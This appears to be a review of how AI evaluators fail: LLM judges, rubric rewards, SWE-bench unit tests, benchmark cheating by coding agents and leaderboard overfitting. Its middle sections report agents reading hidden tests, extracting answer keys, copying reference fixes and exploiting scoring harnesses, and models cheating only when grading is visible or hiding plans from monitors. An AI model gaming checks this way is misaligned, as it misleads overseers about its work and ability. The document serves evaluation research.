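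Zhou based the training reward on a judge that first solved each problem without seeing the answer it was grading. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The experiment therefore shows that this method can prevent false signs of progress, but not that it can make the policy more accurate.

The token limit for the solving judge was eight times as high, but a judge that isn't shown the policy's answer only has to solve each question once. If the policy gives 16 answers to a question, 2,048 tokens come to 128 per answer. A matcher can then compare each answer with the judge's solution, which is used in place of a reference answer.

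More seriously, commit-first judging requires the judge to be able to solve the problem. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and this method loses that advantage. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23, but the gap rose from 59 points to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of the problems wrong.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

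Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, checked eight widely used evaluation frameworks for the repair and found it in none of the 24 relevant default configurations. Nine configurations told the judge to reason step by step with the answer already in view, the version that hadn't worked for Zhou. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a copied typing error.

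Gozel then tested commit-first judging on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in rounds of eight, and the two best programs from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests that the search could use, and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. She counted how many programs scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests.

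| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the winning program merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4), although they don't touch. The ordinary judge found the line that caused this, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Commit-first judging removed the problem because the judge's own program was correct.

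On the second task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly formed durations, so programs with the same fault scored well. At the end of one run, the evaluator gave the programs 0.99, but they scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's program.

Gozel recommends having the judge solve a few tasks before relying on it. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence with Opus 4.8. The model never solved the duration task and solved the interval task only once. The repair's success on the interval task may therefore have been partly luck, since a judge that committed to a wrong program could have steered the search toward that mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, solved the interval task every time, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it even without commit-first judging.

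This check still needs hidden tests, and so an answer key, for at least a sample of tasks. The evidence is also thin. Two of the four tasks showed no gaming because Sonnet 5 solved them from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses evaluators, which is a possible conflict of interest.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports similar errors in ratings of code quality, where a judge rated favourably code that looked good but would fail. The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would eventually run out of memory and crash, while a human expert gave it 1. It also called code "defensive" when that code silently discarded every error.

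Rewriting that judge's instructions four times didn't help. Its overall ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 25 of 54 codebases before the rewrites and 23 after. Asking the judge for its explanation before its score raised the number of exact matches to 28, but this is a small gain, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. Commit-first judging would be hard to use here because a judge can't write down a codebase's quality before seeing the code.

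### Adding a critic

Debate is another way to help a weak judge. One model proposes an answer, a critic argues for or against it, and the judge decides. The judge only has to check specific claims about the answer, such as that a program fails on a certain input, instead of finding the answer itself.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody criticises it. A stronger model acted as proposer and critic, and a weaker one as judge, on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. They measured the judge's macro-F1, the average of its $F_1$ scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones.

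Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while its false-negative rate stayed about the same.

Debate can work even when the judge solves too few problems itself for commit-first judging to work. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the logic puzzles, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 points. Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while Pro solved 62.5%. If Flash had committed to its own answers first, it would therefore have rejected at least about 80% of Pro's correct answers.

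The two pairings that didn't benefit had critics no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also did less checking of their own once a critic had responded. In a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, it had verified the answer in 67–82% of cases under consultancy but only 16–31% under debate. Five pairings are too few for Elasky and colleagues to establish which problem matters more.

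Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. One critique per answer therefore works nearly as well as a full debate and takes fewer model calls. But the experiment did not train a policy against the judge. Such a policy might learn to write wrong answers that the critic also misses, just as Zhou's policy learned to satisfy judges that were not used in its training.

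### Tasks with many good answers

A news article can have many good summaries, so a judge that accepted only one would wrongly reject the others. Even a correct reference summary can mislead a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that giving a judge the original article made its complaints about a summary more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of this gain. The judge may have objected to true statements that the reference left out.

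When there is no answer key, giving a judge the source material helps more than using a more expensive judge. On a benchmark of claims that should agree with a source, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57–59% without the source, where 50% is chance, and 78–80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, yet every judge with the source did better than every judge without it.

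Developers increasingly use rubric scores as the training reward for medical advice or scientific explanations. A person or model writes the criteria before the judge receives the answer, so the judge at least has a fixed standard.

Policies can exploit the judge's mistakes here too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that three frontier models all rejected.

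| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A common mistake was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

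Mahmoud and colleagues say that the strong judge costs substantially more to run. List prices don't make this obvious, since Norman and colleagues give $0.15 per million input tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, the same price as GPT-4o-mini. The strong judge may cost more because it writes more before giving its verdict. It was also more accurate before training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of price from that of initial validity.

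A developer can use a cheap judge for training and a better one to decide when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy against GPT-4o-mini and checked it every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. On science questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

They also tried ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy couldn't rely on the same criteria every time. With about half the criteria ignored, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without this change. Stopping at the original peak would have worked better than continuing with the modified rubric.

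Policies exploit some flaws in a judge much later in training than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted eight biases in a rubric judge, such as a bonus for self-praise. The policy exploited six of them, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers, and it may not have exploited the other two because those features were rare.

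Even with a perfect judge, the rubric may omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with the strong judge, then asked the three frontier models to compare its answers with those of the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

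The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. A policy could therefore gain more by adding material than it lost by adding errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training starts. Developers can also look for them during training by occasionally having models compare answers without the rubric. However, Mahmoud and colleagues had checked their three models against human experts only on individual criteria.

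## Unit tests for coding agents

Programs are easier to evaluate than medical advice or news summaries, because a developer can run them and see what happens. Test suites are therefore the usual evaluators for coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit code and run commands.

Someone still has to decide what the tests check. Many of the tests used to score coding agents come from open-source projects, whose developers wrote them to check their own work.

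### How a test suite scores a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, set the pattern for many later ones. Each task starts from a resolved issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 Python projects. The agent gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix. It doesn't see the original fix, called the reference patch, or the tests that came with it.

The benchmark applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. For the calendar program that crashes on 29 February, the first group might enter 29 February 2024 and the second might enter some ordinary dates. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

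The developer who wrote the reference patch usually wrote the new tests with that patch in mind. The tests may therefore reject a correct patch that differs from it, or accept a patch with faults that the reference patch doesn't have.

### Correct patches that fail

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench's unfair tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair tasks remained. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

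In 49 of the 82, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue doesn't mention, so a patch that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the reference patch fixes three bugs and the tests cover all three.

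OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

If no model could pass a flawed task, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0%, so the model must have passed at least seven flawed tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required or learned it in training. SWE-bench's tasks and solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some of them. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the project had introduced this parameter. Such tests reject correct patches from models that have never seen the later code, which gives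 an advantage to models that have.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure may be higher. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

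Training tasks have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training agents. Two AI models looked for parts of the tests that might reject a correct patch. For each suspicious part, agents then wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference on that point, and ran it. By the audit's count, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) had tests that reject a correct fix. Models from both auditors' families confirmed 963 of these. The auditing models had no data on how often agents failed a task, so this rate doesn't have the selection problem of OpenAI's 59.4%.

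### Wrong patches that pass

A test suite can be too strict about one detail and too lax about another. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured laxness by having a language model write deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then running the real tests on them.

The first version of the paper reported that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks (14 of 49) accepted a wrong patch, a figure that Arunkumar and colleagues and others have repeated. It was too high because, in three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed matched the reference fix. The tests were right to accept these patches, which the model had failed to make wrong. Rajan's revised figure is 22.4% (11 of 49).

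Even the revised figure depends on the attacker and on the definition of a wrong patch. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose to 57.8%, but that attacker could see part of the reference patch. Without this help, the rate was 32.0%. In these rates, a patch counts as wrong if it behaves differently from the reference on some input, which a valid alternative fix might also do. With the original attacker, the rate falls to 16.3% when counting only patches that a human reader considered hacks, and to 8.2% if the difference must involve an input mentioned in the issue.

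Other estimates vary just as much. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites two from earlier work, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a third, from SWE-ABS, a method that adds stronger tests to the benchmark. SWE-Proof searched for inputs on which Claude Opus 4.8's patches behaved differently from the reference patches. Counting any such input as a failure lowered the model's score from 85.0% to 58.2%.

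| What the study counted in SWE-bench Verified | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks for which an attacker found a wrong patch that passes (Rajan) | 22.4% or 57.8% |
| Tasks with at least one wrong patch that passes (cited in RoboBugBench) | 77% |
| Passing patches that stronger tests reject (SWE-ABS) | 20% |
| Passing patches that behave differently from the reference (cited in RoboBugBench) | 29.6% |
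| The same, for Claude Opus 4.8 only (SWE-Proof) | 32% |

The first two rows describe what the tests allow, and the others describe what agents submitted. A task counts in the second row even if 99 of 100 patches that pass its tests are correct.

Rajan found modest evidence that weak tests inflate the scores of published models. Across 134 models, the average pass rate was 14.1 points higher on tasks with exploitable tests than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Rajan at first attributed this gap to the weak tests, but random selections of tasks produced a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three mistaken tasks cut it to 7.6 points. Tasks that an attacker can pass with a wrong patch also tend to be ones that other models can pass with a correct patch. Rajan still found some inflation after repeating the stronger attack three times and allowing for this tendency.

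Adding tests reduces false positives, but it can bring back the first kind of error. SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks and found that its new tests for 53 of them were tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. It revised or removed these tests before producing the figure in the table.

Tests written by a language model can be much worse. In Rajan's repair experiment, 65 of 105 new tests failed on the reference patch itself. One contained a wrong import path, and another asserted the opposite of the function's documented behaviour. An LLM judge read the new tests and predicted whether each would catch the wrong patch it was written for. Running the test could check the judge's approval in 61 cases, and the approval was right in only 31 of them. A developer who adds a test therefore needs to run it on both patches to check that the reference patch passes and the wrong one fails.

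### What maintainers think of passing patches

Maintainers may reject a correct patch because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review patches as they normally would. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, along with 47 of the original human patches. The AI-written patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

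The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. The models' adjusted scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

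Some of the rejected patches had poor style. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue, which the tests should have caught. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR estimates this by fitting a curve of success rate against task length and finding where the curve crosses 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

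The comparison is a little unfair to the models, as METR acknowledges. A human developer usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the patch, whereas the models had one attempt. Newer models, or the same models with better instructions, might do better. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the human patches. In an earlier METR study, METR staff reviewed one model's patches for 18 much larger tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable.

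METR's results and OpenAI's audit could both be right, although they seem to conflict. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests would reject some correct patch, but an agent that fails such a task may still have written an incorrect one. The true rate of wrongly rejected patches could also be well above one in 27, because METR's sample covered only 27 issues and the patches weren't chosen at random.

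Maintainers judge whether code is usable better than tests do, but their verdicts are noisy, since these four rejected a third of the human patches that their projects had merged. They are also expensive. METR paid them by the hour, but its post doesn't give the review times it recorded. If a review takes 20 minutes and a maintainer earns $60 an hour, each verdict costs $20, while running the tests costs almost nothing by comparison.

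### Agents that exploit the scoring

Tests can misjudge the patch an agent submits. An agent that can run commands may also interfere with the scoring, for example by changing the tests or finding a copy of the answer.

It isn't always obvious what counts as cheating. An agent may use a loophole that no instruction forbids, and its developers may not know whether it "understood" that they would object. NIST, the US standards agency, evaluates AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It defines cheating by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the agent understood, because a score obtained in an unintended way doesn't measure what the evaluator wanted to measure and makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the intended rules.

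NIST's account gives several examples from 2025. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks and their answers, models' scores fell by about 15%. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, so models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated most of the time, and more capable models generally cheated more.

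*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested in April 2026. The team built it to exploit the programs that run and score eight well-known benchmarks. Without solving a single task, the agent scored 100% on five benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The researchers blame a lack of isolation between the agents and the systems that evaluate them.

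Because the team designed its agent to cheat, those results show what a determined attacker can get from a benchmark, not how often ordinary models cheat. They also show that the usual worry about weak tests is too narrow, since even a perfect set of tests gives no protection if the agent can access the program that reports the results.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

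METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It then has to decide what to do with those attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These are METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

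| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. METR's tasks also can't reliably measure a horizon anywhere near 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and on the general trend, to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

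Counting every case of cheating as a failure is probably too harsh, since a model that copies an answer might have been able to solve the task anyway. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a repaired version of the benchmark, reports a rare direct measurement. A leading model solved 351 tasks by copying the reference solution from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). Counting all 351 as failures would therefore have understated the model's ability by 237 tasks, while counting them all as successes would have overstated it by 114.

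Rerunning the tasks with the loophole closed is better than choosing between these two rules. It requires the evaluator to find the loophole and pay for a second run, and the model may find another one. (The proportion may also be quite different for harder tasks, where models are less likely to have an honest solution to fall back on.)

### Training on flawed tasks

Developers use tasks like these to train agents as well as to test them. If the tests reject every legitimate patch, training can reinforce only attempts that pass in some other way, so a flawed task may teach a model to look for loopholes.

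In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus in the worst environments they could find, to study the effects. The model learned to hack, and did so in dozens of test cases. But in behavioural tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could make it misbehave in these tests too by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

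An Anthropic study from November 2025, cited by Rajan, had linked reward hacking in coding tasks to much broader misbehaviour, including sabotage. In the newer experiment, most of the damage stayed within tasks that looked graded. If this result holds for other models, a high rate of cheating on benchmarks is weak evidence about how a model behaves in ordinary conversation. It also means a developer can't check for cheating by watching the model when nobody appears to be grading it.

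### How often current models cheat

Two organisations now publish cheating rates for leading models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publishes CheatBench, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives some of the results. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, and Fakti.bg reports the tracker's reward hacking rates.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
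| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Grok | 78% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Gemini | 75% | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

IT Brew doesn't specify the versions of Grok and Gemini, so only the first row is certain to compare the same model. Both sources put Claude far below Grok and Gemini, but they differ on which of those two is worse.

The two organisations describe cheating differently. CheatBench counts shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key, copying a competitor's work or using another loophole. Gray Swan measures how often a model raises its score without completing the task, across 25 scenarios. An agent that copied a competitor's work might still complete the task, so CheatBench could count it as cheating when Gray Swan would not. This may be one reason CheatBench's rates are higher, although the tasks also differ.

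Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work, or not to look up answers online, can sometimes control cheating effectively. METR also believes the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. A cheating rate therefore depends on the tasks and instructions as well as the model.

Some recent models seem to cheat rarely. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's results, at 0.8%. One scenario out of 25 would be 4%, so this figure must be an average over repeated attempts or partial scores. The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are evidence against a simple rule that more capable models cheat more, which the 2025 experiments with impossible tasks had suggested.

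An attacker could pass 9 of the 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark from 2026, with a wrong patch. But Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches submitted by five of the best models and could confirm only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. On an older benchmark of command-line tasks, 4 of 142 passing attempts were wrong, even though Rajan had mostly chosen tasks with thin tests. Some of these may have been honest mistakes.

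These are minimum figures, because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it visibly broke a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. Another study that Rajan cites rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, using different models and a different rule for what counts as wrong. Because the two studies' results differ so much, nobody can say with much confidence how many of DeepSWE's passing patches are good.

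A low rate of detected cheating can also mean that a model has become better at hiding it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, because monitoring that catches minor misbehaviour would probably catch more serious misbehaviour too. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. An outside evaluator cannot rule this out without access to the developer's internal systems.

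### What prevention costs

Checking tests for weaknesses has become cheap enough to do before training. Rajan's original audit of 50 tasks cost $6.04 in model calls, or about 12 cents a task. A later audit of 400 successful attempts from one of NVIDIA's training datasets cost $2.51 and found at least nine wrong fixes that had earned a reward.

Fuzzing the graders doesn't require a language model. Rajan damaged the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, for example by shuffling rows or adding noise, and ran the real graders on the results. Five graders accepted clearly wrong output. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to a file missing other important values. Deliberate attacks on the same tasks had not exposed any of the five flaws.

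Repairing tasks is slower and less reliable. In the SWE-Gym audit, the repair was usually a note to the agent describing the missing requirement without revealing the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the final checks. Repairing SWE-bench Pro took 404 engineer-hours, according to Rajan. At $60 an hour, this would cost about $24,000, or $38 for each of the 642 tasks in the new version. Every later evaluation can use the repaired tasks, so the cost per run is small.

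The engineers closed several loopholes in the new version. It undoes any changes the agent made to the tests before running them, removes the project's later history, and turns off network access while the agent works. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the old version from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the later history.

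These measures need hardly any extra computing. Their main drawback is that they make the tests less realistic, because a programmer at work can search the documentation and read the project's history. An agent that can do neither may perform worse than it would in practice.

The repaired tasks are still exploitable. Rajan sampled 100 of them and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack each one twice, first without and then with access to the tests. At least 23 of the tasks accepted a wrong patch. One patch contained a table of the 16 queries used in the tests. Another was supposed to reject unsafe arguments but rejected only the two used in the tests.

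Hiding the tests helped more on two other benchmarks. The same attacker passed 2 of 62 tasks dishonestly on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 on Terminal-Bench-Science, and only after reading the tests. The thoroughness of the tests is a more likely explanation than price or delay for why the rate was 23% on one benchmark and about 3% or less on the others, because all three use automatic tests that give a result soon after the agent finishes.

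Hiding tests from the agent during a run costs almost nothing, but it isn't enough if the tests are public. Agents can't see SWE-bench's tests while they work, for example, but the models may have learned them in training. Keeping tests secret requires new, unpublished tasks, an approach OpenAI describes as resource-intensive. Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check for mistakes, and a developer who submits many versions of a model can still learn something about the tests from the scores.

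The remaining safeguard is to read the agent's transcripts. If a transcript has 200,000 tokens and input costs $5 per million tokens, an LLM judge could read it for $1, so checking one run of SWE-bench Pro's 731 original tasks would cost about $730. If a person paid $60 an hour needed 30 minutes per transcript, the same job would cost about $22,000. A developer could have the judge read every transcript and a person read only those it flags, but this would miss any cheating that the judge doesn't recognise.

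Transcripts are most useful when the model hasn't been trained to make them look innocent. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, it may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. METR therefore counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company doesn't train its models against their written reasoning.

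## Leaderboards that answer repeated queries

Leaderboards, which rank systems by their test scores, often let a developer submit many versions of a model and compare the scores. The developer can learn about a hidden test this way without seeing its answers.

Leaderboards also help separate the effect of repeated queries from the effects of price and delay. The thousandth submission costs the organisers about as much to score as the first, and the score arrives just as quickly, so if scores become less trustworthy as submissions accumulate, neither price nor delay can be the reason.

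### Beating a test by guessing

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions and the organisers keep the answers secret. A competitor submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set gets about 5,000 questions right, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 50$ questions, or half a percentage point. The best of the 1,000 scores will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 51.6%.

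Combining the submissions works much better. If a submission scores 49.7%, flipping all its answers gives 50.3%. Scores are on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean, so after the competitor flips every submission that scored below 50%, the average score is 50.4%.

The competitor then takes a majority vote on each question. On average, 504 of the 1,000 votes are right, 4 more than half, and the standard deviation is about 16 votes. The right answer therefore starts with a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is enough to win the vote on about 60% of the questions. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the expected score is approximately

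$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

as long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

| Random submissions | Best single score | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The competitor still knows nothing about the subject and would get half of any new questions right.

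In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated a version of this attack that discards submissions scoring below 50% instead of flipping them. The leaderboard used only 4,000 of the test's 12,000 answers. The majority vote's score on those 4,000 rose well above 50%, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at about 50%.

The error comes from using earlier scores to construct a later submission. If the competitor had fixed all 1,000 submissions in advance, then by a standard bound every score would be within 2.3 points of its true value with 95% probability. The majority vote is only one more submission, but its score is off by 10 points. The bound doesn't cover it because the competitor chose it after seeing the other scores.

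Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem, in which each question asked of a dataset may depend on earlier answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to reuse a hidden dataset safely. Analysts can use the training data freely but can query the hidden data only through an algorithm that limits what the replies reveal. If a short description can record the whole exchange, only a limited number of exchanges are possible, so ordinary statistics can cover every conclusion an analyst might reach.

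### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt apply a similar idea to leaderboards. Their mechanism, the Ladder, compares each submission with the competitor's previous best. If the new submission is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the competitor learns only that the submission did not improve by more than the margin.

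The majority vote works only if the submitter knows whether each random submission scored above or below half, and the Ladder rarely shows this. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, regardless of the number of submissions.

Blum and Hardt also give a version in which the organisers don't have to choose a margin. It requires an improvement of one standard error, which is about 0.7 points for two random submissions in the example above. If the first submission scores 50%, the next has to score above 50.7%, and about 8% of random guesses do. If one of those scores 50.9%, the next improvement has to reach 51.6%, which fewer than one guess in a thousand does, so the competitor soon stops learning anything.

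On an ordinary leaderboard with $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the worst-case error grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than about $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by about 32 but raises the Ladder's bound by at most about a quarter.

Rounding the scores is simpler but much less effective. If the leaderboard in the example rounded to whole percentages, about a third of the random submissions would still show 49% or less, or 51% or more. A majority vote among only those would score about 61%, slightly more than before, because it leaves out the least informative submissions. Rounding to the nearest five points would make every random submission show 50%. But a competitor with a real score near 52.5% could still make small changes and see which ones raised the displayed score from 50%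 to 55%.

The Ladder is less effective against a competitor with several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest comparing each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard, whichever account they came from. This doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

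### Why ordinary competitors do less damage

Real competitors seem to cause much less overfitting than the attack could. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests. Kaggle scored 1,785 submissions from 200 teams on 3,600 public test items, then used another 8,400 private items for the final ranking. The 50 leading submissions generally did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, whereas overfitting would have made them do better on the public items. Chance could explain the difference. The Ladder would have produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard.

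*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Public benchmarks that researchers had reused for years also remained reliable for ranking models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had been overfitting their models to quirks of the old images, the later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

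This is better evidence about how people use leaderboards than the guessing example, which only shows what a determined attacker could do. Several things probably explain the difference. Blum and Hardt point out that competitors who keep a new version only when it clearly beats the old one are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Kaggle also awards prizes based on the private items, so an inflated public score does not win a prize.

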